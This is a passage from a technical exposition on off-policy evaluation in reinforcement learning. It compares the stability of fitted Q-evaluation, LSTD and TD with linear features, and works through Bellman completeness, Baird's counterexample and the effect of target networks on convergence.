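$$W = \gamma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}C\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

It has the same eigenvalues as $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C$, but acts on rescaled parameters $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$, whose length equals the $\mu$-norm of the corresponding function. They then define the Lyapunov matrix

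$$P = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W^\top)^j W^j, \qquad\text{which solves}\qquad P = W^\top P\,W + I.$$

The sum is finite exactly when $\rho(W) < 1$. For an initial error $x$ in the rescaled parameters, $x^\top P x = \sum_j \|W^j x\|^2$ is the total squared error over all future rounds. The largest eigenvalue of $P$, $\|P\|$, is the largest total that an initial error of length 1 can produce.

Their four-state example shows why the eigenvalues alone are not enough. In one version of it, the data come equally from two states with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the next states have features $(0,10)$ and $(0.1,0)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

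$$W = 0.9\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $0.9$ and $-0.9$, so FQE is stable. But an error of 1 in the second parameter becomes an error of 9 in the first parameter after one round, then an error of 0.81 in the second parameter after the next. The norm of the Lyapunov matrix, $\|P\|$, is about 238 because the matrix accounts for this intermediate growth.

The error bound for FQE says that, with enough samples $n$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

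$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big|\hat Q - Q^\pi\big| \;\lesssim\; \mathrm{cond}(P)\,\|P\|^2\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \text{a term that shrinks like } e^{-T/(2\|P\|)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cond}(P)$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$, and $\lesssim$ omits constants and some standard quantities from the analysis of linear regression. The square-root factor is the usual rate for regression with $d$ features. The last term is the error from stopping after $T$ rounds.

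The proof compares two power series, one with the true matrices and one with their estimates. It requires the estimation error in $W$ to be at most $1/(6\|P\|^2)$, which ensures that the estimated matrix is stable too. The terms of both series then shrink geometrically, and the difference between the series is at most proportional to the estimation errors in the rewards and transitions. In the four-state example, the factor in front of the square root is about 4.6 million, so the theorem guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes, although the actual error could be much smaller than the bound.

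In other problems the bound is much better than the usual bounds, which depend on the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Perdomo and colleagues describe a process that stays in its first state with probability $q$ and otherwise moves permanently to a state whose feature and expected reward are both zero. If all the data come from the first state, $P = 1/(1-(q\gamma)^2)$. For $q$ up to 0.7 this is below 2 for every discount factor, although the effective horizon grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The bound depends on how long errors persist under the update, and here they disappear when the process leaves the first state.

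### What LSTD gains, and where it fails

The corresponding bound for LSTD is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big|\hat Q - Q^\pi\big| \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(I-W)^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix changes the length of a vector. There is no term for the number of rounds. The proof is a standard argument about how errors in a matrix affect its inverse.

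LSTD's condition is strictly weaker than FQE's. If every eigenvalue of $W$ is inside the unit circle, none equals 1, so $I - W$ is invertible and so is $A$. Perdomo and colleagues also show that $1/\sigma_{\min}(I-W)$ is at most a constant times $\mathrm{cond}(P)^{1/2}\|P\|$, so the guarantee for LSTD is never worse than the one for FQE, apart from constants. To show that the converse fails, they use the two-state chain with $p = \gamma = 0.9$. There the FQE multiplier is 1.52 and $A = -0.68$, so FQE diverges while LSTD has a unique and correct solution. (They also state that the chain is invertible for every $p$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This is a slip, since $A = 0.4 - 1.2p$ is zero at $p = 1/3$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.)

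*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also assumes throughout that $\Sigma$ and $A$ are invertible. Jiang and Xie point out that the smallest singular value of $A$ must play the role that coverage plays in other guarantees, but is hard to interpret when the data are off-policy.

The chain shows that LSTD's success can have little to do with coverage in the ordinary sense. If the target policy starts in state 1, the largest ratio of its occupancy to the data distribution is 1.8 at $p = 1/2$ and 1.35 at $p = 1/3$. A lower ratio means better coverage, yet LSTD works at $p = 1/2$ and fails at $p = 1/3$. It also performs badly near $p = 1/3$. At $p = 0.35$, $A = -0.02$, so any error in $b$ is multiplied by 50.

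No other way of using the same averages would help at $p = 1/3$. Compare two reward functions on the chain. In the first, all rewards are zero, so the true parameter is 0. In the second, the reward is 0.8 in state 1 and −0.2 in state 2. The value of state 2 is then $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$, and the value of state 1 is $0.8 + 0.9\cdot(-2) = -1$, so the class again contains the true value function, now with parameter −1. But in the second case

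$$b = \tfrac13\cdot 1\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac23\cdot 2\cdot(-0.2) = 0,$$

exactly as in the first. $\Sigma$ and $C$ do not depend on rewards, so they agree as well. Any estimator that uses only $\Sigma$, $C$ and $b$ must return the same answer for both problems, and be wrong on at least one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove this for every problem in which the class contains the true value function and $\Sigma$ is invertible but $A$ is not. They take a nonzero vector $v$ with $Av = 0$ and add a multiple of $(\gamma\phi' - \phi)^\top v$ to the reward. This changes the true parameters by the same multiple of $-v$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. The result applies to TD, FQE and LSTD. Variance reduction or a better solver can't solve the problem, because it remains even with infinite data.

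The paper's definition of a linear estimator also allows it to use the average reward, but the construction doesn't keep that fixed: on the chain, the average is 0 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The proof therefore covers estimators that use $\Sigma$, $C$ and $b$ alone.

The impossibility result applies to methods that use only these averages. At $p = 1/3$ the data include both states, so a table with a separate value for each state would give the right answer in either case. The theorem does not apply to Bellman residual minimisation, which fits $\theta$ by reducing the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, because that method also uses the correlation between rewards and the next features.

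### Assumptions that imply stability

Earlier work had proved convergence under several assumptions, and Perdomo and colleagues show how these assumptions relate to stability and invertibility. One assumption, low distribution shift, requires that every linear function of the features have a mean square at the next step less than $1/\gamma^2$ times its mean square in the data. This is the linear-feature version of the bound on $\kappa$ in the previous section, and on-policy data satisfy it. Another, which Kolter proposed in 2011, requires that the block matrix with $\Sigma$ in both diagonal blocks and $C$ and $C^\top$ in the off-diagonal blocks have no negative eigenvalues.

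Both assumptions imply that $W$ shortens every vector, so each FQE round reduces the $\mu$-norm of the error. TD then converges too, because $\theta^\top A\theta$ is positive for every nonzero $\theta$. In 2020, Mou and colleagues assumed only this positivity, in an equivalent form, to analyse a stochastic version of LSTD. It guarantees that TD converges but not that FQE does, as the chain with features $1$ and $-2$ shows.

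Bellman completeness, by contrast, guarantees stability without guaranteeing that TD converges.

| Assumption | FQE converges | TD converges | LSTD is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low distribution shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kolter's matrix condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $\theta^\top A\theta > 0$ for all $\theta \neq 0$ | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | Yes | Not always | Yes |

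The table covers the case where $\Sigma$ is invertible and the class contains the true value function. None of the assumptions listed in the table is necessary for stability. The four-state example above is stable but violates low distribution shift, Kolter's condition and the positivity condition, and Perdomo and colleagues give a two-state problem that is stable but not Bellman complete.

### Target networks in the linear case

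A target network that stays frozen for $t$ gradient steps at a time gives a method between TD and FQE. Wu and colleagues call its linear version partial fitted Q-iteration, or partial FQE in the terms used here. All three methods have the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + M(b - A\theta),$$

with a different matrix $M$, known as a preconditioner, in each case:

$$M_{\text{TD}} = \alpha I, \qquad M_{\text{partial}} = \alpha\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(I-\alpha\Sigma)^i, \qquad M_{\text{FQE}} = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

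The middle formula approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$ as $t$ grows if $\alpha$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. A preconditioner doesn't change the solution of a linear system, but it can determine whether an iteration converges to that solution.

To see the effect of $t$, write $S = (I-\alpha\Sigma)^t$ for the part of the gap to the regression solution that remains after $t$ steps. The error then changes by

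$$e \leftarrow \big[(I-S)\,\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C + S\big]\,e,$$

so partial FQE takes a weighted average of the FQE solution and the old parameters. On the chain with features $1$ and $-2$ and a step size of 0.2, the multipliers are as follows.

| Steps per target | 1 (TD) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | No limit (FQE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error multiplier | 0.46 | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.96 | −1.04 | −1.33 |

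Two steps per target work far better than one, but the method diverges with eight. A target network can therefore make TD less stable. On the original chain with equal shares, the multiplier is an average of 1 and 1.08 for small steps, and the method diverges for every $t$.

If TD converges with small steps, then so does partial FQE with any fixed number $t$ of steps per target, but the largest step size at which it converges may shrink towards zero as $t$ grows. In the example with features $1$ and $-2$, $t = 100$ requires a step size below about 0.017. FQE corresponds to unlimited $t$ at a fixed step size, so it may or may not converge when TD does.

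Wu and colleagues prove that, when $A$ is invertible, FQE converges if and only if partial FQE converges for all sufficiently large $t$, at every step size below the limit above. So if FQE converges, freezing the target for long enough makes gradient-based training converge too, even where plain TD would diverge.

They also identify a class of problems in which TD and FQE either both converge or both diverge. In this class, $A$ is invertible and has no positive off-diagonal entries, and neither $\Sigma^{-1}$ nor $\Sigma^{-1}C$ has negative entries. The original two-state chain meets these conditions, and both methods fail on it when $p \ge 1/3$. The version with features $1$ and $-2$ does not meet them because its $C$ is negative.

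### Linearly dependent features

So far $\Sigma$ has been invertible, which rules out redundant features. If the same feature appears twice, both $\Sigma$ and $A$ are singular, but only the sum of the feature's two weights affects the estimate. This kind of singularity is harmless, unlike the one at $p = 1/3$, where different solutions of $A\theta = b$ represent different value functions.

Wu and colleagues separate the two cases with a condition they call rank invariance, which requires $A$ to have the same rank as $\Sigma$. Under coverage, this means that $A$ maps a parameter change to zero only if the change leaves every estimated value unchanged. If the class contains the true value function, every solution of $A\theta = b$ represents it if and only if rank invariance holds. $A$ is invertible when rank invariance holds and the features are also linearly independent. Some earlier work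 claimed that linearly independent features guarantee a unique fixed point, but the chain at $p = 1/3$ is a counterexample.

When $\Sigma$ is singular, FQE only has to replace $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the pseudoinverse $\Sigma^\dagger$, which gives the solution with the smallest norm among the equally good regression solutions. Under rank invariance, FQE has a single fixed point and converges if and only if $\rho(\gamma\Sigma^\dagger C) < 1$.

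When the features may be linearly dependent, TD's convergence condition has three parts. The equation $A\theta = b$ must have a solution, every nonzero eigenvalue of $A$ must have a positive real part, and the eigenvalue zero, if present, must have as many independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity. TD's limit can depend on its starting point, because its updates never change the redundant part of the parameters. All three requirements hold with on-policy data, so Wu and colleagues could drop the assumption of independent features from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence result.

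With dependent features, $M_{\text{partial}}$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, but this does not support their further warning that taking more steps per target will probably make partial FQE more divergent. $M_{\text{partial}}$ grows only in redundant directions, in which changing the parameters alters no estimate on the data. The vector $b - A\theta$ is an average of feature vectors from the data, so it has no component in those directions, and multiplying it by the growing part of $M_{\text{partial}}$ always gives zero. They show this cancellation for problems in which every state-action pair has a linearly independent feature vector, but the argument does not need that restriction.

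## What Bellman completeness guarantees for FQE, and why TD can still diverge

FQE goes wrong on the two-state chain because the regression can't reproduce its targets. Bellman completeness rules this out. A function class $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete for the target policy if

$$Tf \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

Realizability requires the class to contain $Q^\pi$, whereas completeness requires it to contain the Bellman image of every function in the class. The chain's class contains the true value function but is not complete, because it contains the estimates $(1, 2)$ but not their image $(1.8, 1.8)$. A complete class that is finite or linear, however, always contains $Q^\pi$. Applying $T$ repeatedly to any member gives functions that stay in the class and converge to $Q^\pi$, and finite and linear classes contain the limits of their convergent sequences.

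FQE only needs the function class to contain the Bellman images of the functions it produces. But those functions depend on the random data and can't be known in advance, so Jiang and Xie state the assumption for every function in the class.

If $Tf$ is in the class, projecting it onto the class leaves it unchanged. With unlimited data that include every state-action pair, FQE then computes $f_{k+1} = Tf_k$ exactly, and its largest error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. The data distribution affects the regression only by weighting the errors of fit, and here there are none. A data set with 99% of its transitions at one state therefore gives the same sequence of estimates as a balanced one.

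For linear classes, we can watch the data distribution cancel. Completeness says that $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'^\top\theta \mid s,a]$ is linear in the features for every $\theta$. Setting $\theta = 0$ shows that the expected reward is linear, so the second term must be linear too. There is therefore a matrix $B$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi' \mid s,a] = B\,\phi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } (s,a).$$

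*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* notes that the present features then predict the expected next features exactly. Therefore $C = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi'^\top] = \Sigma B^\top$, and $\Sigma^{-1}C = B^\top$, which does not depend on $\mu$. An eigenvector of $B^\top$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ represents a function whose expected next value is $\lambda$ times its present value. The magnitude of that expected value can't exceed the function's maximum magnitude, so $|\lambda| \le 1$. The FQE matrix $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}C$ therefore has spectral radius at most $\gamma$, and FQE is stable. The only further requirement is that $\Sigma$ be invertible, which is possible even when some state-action pairs never occur in the data.

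### How regression errors add up over the rounds

With finite data, each regression only approximates its target. Let $e_k = f_k - Tf_{k-1}$ be the error of round $k$, and suppose $\|e_k\|_\mu \le \varepsilon$ in every round. We get the guarantee for FQE by tracking how these errors affect the final estimate.

The first step is to bound $\varepsilon$. Under completeness each round is an ordinary regression whose class contains the right answer, so the usual theory applies. For a finite class, rewards between 0 and 1, and values up to $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$, Jamieson gives the bound

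$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{20\,V_{\max}^2 \ln(2|\mathcal{F}|^2K/\delta)}{n}$$

for all $K$ rounds at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of functions appears squared because all rounds reuse the same $n$ transitions. The targets in round $k$ depend on $f_{k-1}$, which depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for every target function that the class could supply. Jamieson proves it for the version of the algorithm that looks for the best policy, but the argument is the same for evaluation.

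These worst-case bounds require a lot of data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a million functions, 50 rounds and 95% confidence, guaranteeing $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes about 700 million transitions. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1, on values that range from 0 to 10, takes about 7 million.

Next, write $Pf$ for the expected value of $f$ at the next pair under the target policy, so that $Tf - Tg = \gamma P(f-g)$. Since $Q^\pi = TQ^\pi$,

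$$f_K - Q^\pi = (f_K - Tf_{K-1}) + (Tf_{K-1} - TQ^\pi) = e_K + \gamma P(f_{K-1} - Q^\pi).$$

The last bracket has the same form as the left side, one round earlier. Substituting repeatedly gives

$$f_K - Q^\pi = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t P^t e_{K-t} + \gamma^K P^K (f_0 - Q^\pi).$$

Now average over the starting states and the target policy's first action. Applying $P^t$ and then averaging is the same as averaging over $d_t$, the distribution of the state-action pair that the target policy reaches after $t$ steps. The error in the policy's estimated value is therefore

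$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{d_t}[e_{K-t}] + \gamma^K\, \mathbb{E}_{d_K}[f_0 - Q^\pi].$$

This identity holds whether or not the class is complete. Completeness matters only because it lets the regressions make every $e_k$ small.

Jiang and Xie interpret $f_k$, when FQE starts from $f_0 = 0$, as an estimate of the value of a problem that stops after $k$ steps. In this reading, the last round's regression error counts at the first step of the target policy's trajectory, the previous round's error counts at the second step, and so on. The formula's final term is the reward that the truncated problem leaves out.

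The remaining difficulty is that the regression controls errors under $\mu$, while the formula averages them under $d_t$. Coverage connects the two. If $d_t(s,a) \le C\,\mu(s,a)$ for every pair and every $t$, with $C$ now a number rather than the matrix, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_t}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d_t}[e^2]} \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]} \le \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

The discount weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

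$$\text{error in the policy's value} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K V_{\max}.$$

With $C = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term is $2 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 10 = 0.2$. The second term is about 0.1 after 44 rounds and 0.0003 after 100. Beyond 100 rounds, only more data or better coverage can noticeably improve the guarantee.

The mismatch between the policies enters once, under a square root, rather than once per step as in importance sampling. The error bound still grows quickly with the horizon. Since $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $V_{\max}$, the first term grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a given amount of data. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $0.99$ multiplies the data needed for the same absolute error by about 10,000, or by about 100 if the permitted error grows in proportion to $V_{\max}$. Jamieson's bound for finding the best policy has a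 further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and its $C$ has to cover every policy because the learned policy isn't known beforehand.

Without discounting, the weights in the sum would not shrink, and small errors could accumulate forever. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, study the average reward per step, with no discount factor. They point out that accurate regressions are not enough in this setting, because even exact value iteration with a table can fail to produce a good policy. To fix this, they mix each new fit with the starting function, which gets a weight of $2/(k+2)$ in round $k$. In the resulting bound after $K$ rounds, the effect of the starting point falls like $1/K$, but the effect of the regression errors grows in proportion to $K$, so longer runs require more accurate regressions.

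### Why coverage is still needed

Completeness does not make up for missing data. Suppose the function class allows a separate value for each state of the two-state chain, which makes it complete, but all the recorded transitions start in state 1 and lead to state 2. The data then contain no information about the reward in state 2. They would be identical whether that reward were 0 or 1, although the value of state 2 would be 0 in the first case and 10 in the second.

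The class must also represent Bellman images outside the data. Suppose the single feature again has values 1 and 2, and all the data are at state 1. The regression can match any target at state 1, so its error under $\mu$ is always zero. But the value it implies for state 2 is twice as large, and each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.8. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) states this requirement explicitly for its setting, where the class has to approximate the targets on the full state-action domain, including actions that the target policy chooses but that never appear in the data.

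FQE also needs slightly stronger coverage than a bounded ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the data distribution. The errors $e_k$ differ from round to round, so the data must cover each $d_t$ separately, as Jiang and Xie note. If the target policy starts in state 1 of the chain and $p = 0.1$, its occupancy is 0.1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, the same as in the data, so the usual ratio is 1. But the first step is always in state 1, and only a tenth of the data comes from that state, so the $C$ in the bound above is 10.

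Using the worst step's coefficient for every step gives a bound of $31.6\,\varepsilon$, which is looser than necessary here. With a separate coefficient for each step, the first step contributes $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon$ and all later steps together contribute $9\sqrt{1/0.9}\,\varepsilon$, for a total of $12.6\,\varepsilon$.

For linear classes, completeness makes each error $e_k$ a linear function of the features, so the largest ratio of mean squares over feature directions can replace the largest ratio of probabilities.

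When the goal is one number for the whole policy, an even weaker condition is enough. Write the error of a round as $e = \phi^\top w$ and let $\bar\phi_t$ be the mean feature vector under $d_t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_t}[e]\big| = \big|\bar\phi_t^\top w\big| \le \sqrt{\bar\phi_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_t}\;\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w} = \sqrt{\bar\phi_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_t}\;\|e\|_\mu.$$

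So $C$ can be $\bar\phi_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_t$, which depends on a single direction in feature space. Suppose the data contain the feature vectors $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ equally often, while the target policy visits $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ equally often. The second feature hardly varies in the data, and the ratio of mean squares in its direction is 100. But the target policy's mean feature vector is $(1, 0)$, so the new measure is 1. An error in the second weight raises one of the two values and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. The estimate of the policy's overall value can therefore be good even when the estimates for individual state-action pairs are poor.

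*A Unifying View of Coverage* connects this measure to LSTD through an error bound that does not assume completeness. The bound uses the matrix $B^\top = \Sigma^{-1}C$ to predict how the mean features evolve. Under completeness the prediction is exact, and the bound reduces to the measure above with the mean taken over the target policy's occupancy. Without completeness the predicted features can be far from the real ones. On the chain with equal shares, $B = 3/2.5 = 1.2$, so the predicted feature grows by 20% at every step without limit, while the real feature stays at 2 from the second step on.

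### When completeness holds only approximately

Few classes satisfy completeness exactly, so the standard bounds include a term for the violation. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from the class to the Bellman image of one of its members:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\,\|g - Tf\|_\mu.$$

With unlimited data, the regression returns the nearest member of the class, so its error is at most $\mathcal{I}$ in every round. The argument of the previous pages then applies with $\varepsilon = \mathcal{I}$, so after many rounds the error of FQE is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\mathcal{I}/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that more data can't reduce. With $C = 4$, the bound is 20 times the inherent Bellman error at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

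The two-state chain shows how large the term can be in a class that contains the exact answer. For a linear class with unlimited parameters, $\mathcal{I}$ is infinite under realizability unless it is zero, because the misfit grows in proportion to the distance from the true parameters. So restrict the class to $|\theta| \le B$, where $B$ is now a number, and let $p = 0.5$. The worst case is $\theta = B$, whose Bellman image is $1.8B$ in both states. The best fit allowed is $\theta = B$ again, with errors of $0.8B$ and $-0.2B$, so

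$$\mathcal{I} = \sqrt{\tfrac12(0.8B)^2 + \tfrac12(0.2B)^2} \approx 0.58B.$$

The misspecification error, the distance from the true value function to the class, is zero.

FQE no longer diverges on this restricted class. If $\theta$ starts positive, it grows by 8% a round until it reaches $B$, then stays there. Starting from $0.01B$, this takes 60 rounds. The final estimates are $B$ and $2B$, although the true values are 0, and they depend only on the limit chosen for $\theta$. Someone watching the estimates settle might mistake this for successful convergence. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because if the target policy starts in state 1, it allows an error of about $8.2B$, more than any estimate in the class could produce.

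### Measuring the violation relative to the Bellman error

An additive term such as $\mathcal{I}$ is pessimistic for a method that ends up near the true value function, because it charges for the worst function in the class. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures the violation as a proportion instead:

$$\beta = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\,\frac{\|g - Tf\|_\mu}{\|f - Tf\|_\mu}.$$

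The denominator is the size of the Bellman error, which measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The numerator is the part of this error that no function in the class can remove. Since $g = f$ is always allowed, $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 under completeness. If the class is realizable, the numerator goes to 0 as $f$ approaches $Q^\pi$.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that FQE has converged to some $f$, so that $f$ is the best fit to its own targets up to a statistical error $\varepsilon$, that is, $\|f - \Pi Tf\|_\mu \le \varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality,

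$$\|f - Tf\|_\mu \le \|f - \Pi Tf\|_\mu + \|\Pi Tf - Tf\|_\mu \le \varepsilon + \beta\,\|f - Tf\|_\mu,$$

and therefore $\|f - Tf\|_\mu \le \varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. Using the same $f$ in every round of the earlier identity turns this into a bound on the policy's value,

$$\text{error in the policy's value} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $C$ only has to compare Bellman errors under the target policy's occupancy with those under the data. Zanette proves a bound of this form for finite classes, with $\varepsilon$ of the order $\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n}$, and extends the analysis to richer ones. As long as $\beta < 1$, the error goes to zero with more data, even if the inherent Bellman error is large. A violation of $\beta = 0.7$ multiplies the error by about 3. (When $\beta$ is close to 1 and data are limited, the older additive bound can still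 be the tighter one.)

The result describes the fixed point, so it applies to FQE only if FQE reaches it. On the chain without a limit on $\theta$, whether FQE reaches the fixed point is almost unrelated to the properties that the result describes.

| Share of data at state 1 | FQE multiplier | $\beta$ | Factor $1/(1-\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
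| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

At one third, every $\theta$ is a fixed point, which is what $\beta = 1$ means in a linear class. The last row has by far the smallest violation of completeness, yet FQE diverges fastest there. When nearly all the data are at state 1, the regression can fit almost all of its targets, so $\beta$ is small. But fitting state 1 well gives state 2 a value that is far too high, and the next round's targets come from state 2. LSTD does not iterate, so it would benefit from the small $\beta$. Zanette notes that temporal-difference methods do not always converge, and leaves open whether any efficient method can find such solutions in general.

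### Baird's example: TD diverges in a complete class

TD can diverge even when completeness holds and its steps are small. The standard example is Baird's, published in 1995. The version in *Off-policy methods with approximation* has seven states and two actions. One action leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of the first six states at random. All rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.99$. The target policy always chooses the action leading to state 7, while the behaviour policy visits all seven states equally often.

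The estimate has eight weights. It equals $2w_i + w_8$ in each state $i$ from 1 to 6, and $w_7 + 2w_8$ in state 7. The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the weights can produce any seven state values. The class therefore contains every value function, which makes it Bellman complete. TD still diverges at any positive step size, even when its updates use exact averages instead of random samples.

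In the slides, all weights start at 1 except $w_7 = 10$. The estimated value is therefore 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for state 7. All seven states lead to state 7, so the target is $0.99 \cdot 12 = 11.88$ everywhere. The estimates for the first six states are far below the target, so their updates raise the shared weight $w_8$. The estimate for state 7 is slightly above the target, so its update lowers $w_8$, but only a little. After one averaged update with step size 0.01, the estimate for state 7 has risen to 12.15, even though its target was below 12. This raises the targets for all seven states.

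FQE converges here. The regression can match all seven targets exactly, so every estimate becomes 0.99 times the previous estimate for state 7, and the errors shrink by 1% a round. Baird's original example estimated Q-values, with 14 features for the 14 state-action pairs. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) points out that these features are also linearly independent, so they amount to a change of basis from an ordinary table. Q-learning, the form of TD used to find the best policy, still diverges with them.

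### A version with two states

Adding a second feature to the two-state chain produces the same failure in a form that we can check by hand. Let the feature vectors be $(1, 0.5)$ in state 1 and $(2, 0)$ in state 2. They are linearly independent, so the class contains every pair of values and is complete. With $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.225 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \Sigma - 0.9\,C = \begin{pmatrix} -0.68 & 0.45 \\ -0.36 & 0.225 \end{pmatrix}.$$

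The trace of $A$ is $-0.455$ and its determinant is $0.009$. Its eigenvalues are about $-0.43$ and $-0.02$, both negative, so TD moves away from the answer at every positive step size. For FQE the relevant matrix is

$$\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0. FQE converges, and the matrix would be the same for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

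If both methods start at $\theta = (1, 0)$, the estimates are 1 and 2 and the target in both states is 1.8. FQE sets $\theta = (0.9, 1.8)$, which gives exactly 1.8 in each state. This is possible because the second weight affects only state 1. TD moves the weights along the feature vectors, so each sample at state 1 raises the first weight twice as much as the second. The first weight has twice as much effect in state 2 as in state 1, so an update at state 1 raises the value of state 2 by 1.6 times as much as the value of state 1. With a step size of 0.1, the averaged update gives estimates of 1.09 and 2.14, which moves state 2 away from its target. Samples at state 2 would correct this, but they make up only a tenth of the data. For these features, TD fails whenever $p$ is at least 0.42.

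If the class and data stay the same but the features become a table with one weight per state, TD converges, because $A$ has eigenvalues $0.9$ and $0.01$. Completeness depends only on the set of functions, which is the same for both choices of features. FQE and LSTD also return the same estimates under either choice. TD's behaviour depends on the features themselves, since they determine how an update at one state changes the estimates at others. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the FQE update removes this dependence.

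Because FQE converges in a complete class, TD with a small enough step size also converges if a target network stays frozen for long enough. In the two-state version with a step size of 0.1, the method diverges if it refreshes the target after 51 steps or fewer and converges if it waits 52 or more. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) reports the same test on Baird's example with a step size of 0.01. The method diverged with refreshes every 1, 5 or 10 steps, more slowly at the longer intervals, and converged with refreshes every 500 steps or more.

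The interval has to grow as the step size falls, because smaller steps make the regression slower to progress towards each target. At a step size of 0.01, the two-state version needs about 515 steps per target instead of 52. For the same reason, Fellows and colleagues find that a target network with a fixed interval brings no lasting benefit if the step sizes shrink to zero, as they do in classical convergence proofs. In the long run, the method then behaves like plain TD and diverges wherever TD does.

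## Which function classes are Bellman complete

The guarantee for FQE in a complete class is useful only if we can find such a class. The class of all functions of the state-action pair is complete, because the Bellman operator always returns another such function. A table with one entry per pair represents this class, but filling it in requires data on every pair. The class that contains only $Q^\pi$ is also complete, because $TQ^\pi = Q^\pi$, but we can't write it down without already knowing $Q^\pi$. Any useful class is between these two in size and relies on some regularity in the rewards and transitions.

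### Merging states that behave alike

A simple way to shrink a table is to merge entries. For example, a robot's camera might produce thousands of images at the same position, and a class could give all of them one value. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that for such a class to be complete, the grouping must be a bisimulation, which means that for every action, merged states have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

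When evaluating a single policy, we can group state-action pairs instead. Let $P(G \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the next pair under the target policy falls in group $G$. If $f$ has the value $f_G$ throughout each group, then

$$(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_G P(G \mid s,a)\, f_G.$$

If merged pairs have the same $r$ and the same $P(G \mid s,a)$ for every group $G$, they also have the same $Tf$ for every $f$ in the class, so the class is complete. The converse also holds. Applying $T$ to the zero function gives $r$, so completeness requires equal rewards within each group. Applying $T$ to the function that is 1 on $G$ and 0 elsewhere gives $r + \gamma P(G \mid s,a)$, so the transition probabilities must also be equal within each group. Chen and Jiang prove the corresponding equivalence for the operator that takes the best next action.

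Merging pairs with equal true values is not enough. Suppose one pair pays 0.9 and ends the process, while another pays nothing and leads to a final reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ both are worth 0.9, so a class that merges them can still contain $Q^\pi$. But their immediate rewards differ, so the class is not complete. (FQE converges on classes of this kind even without completeness.)

### Linear MDPs

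For linear classes the best-known sufficient condition is a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities and rewards factor through the features:

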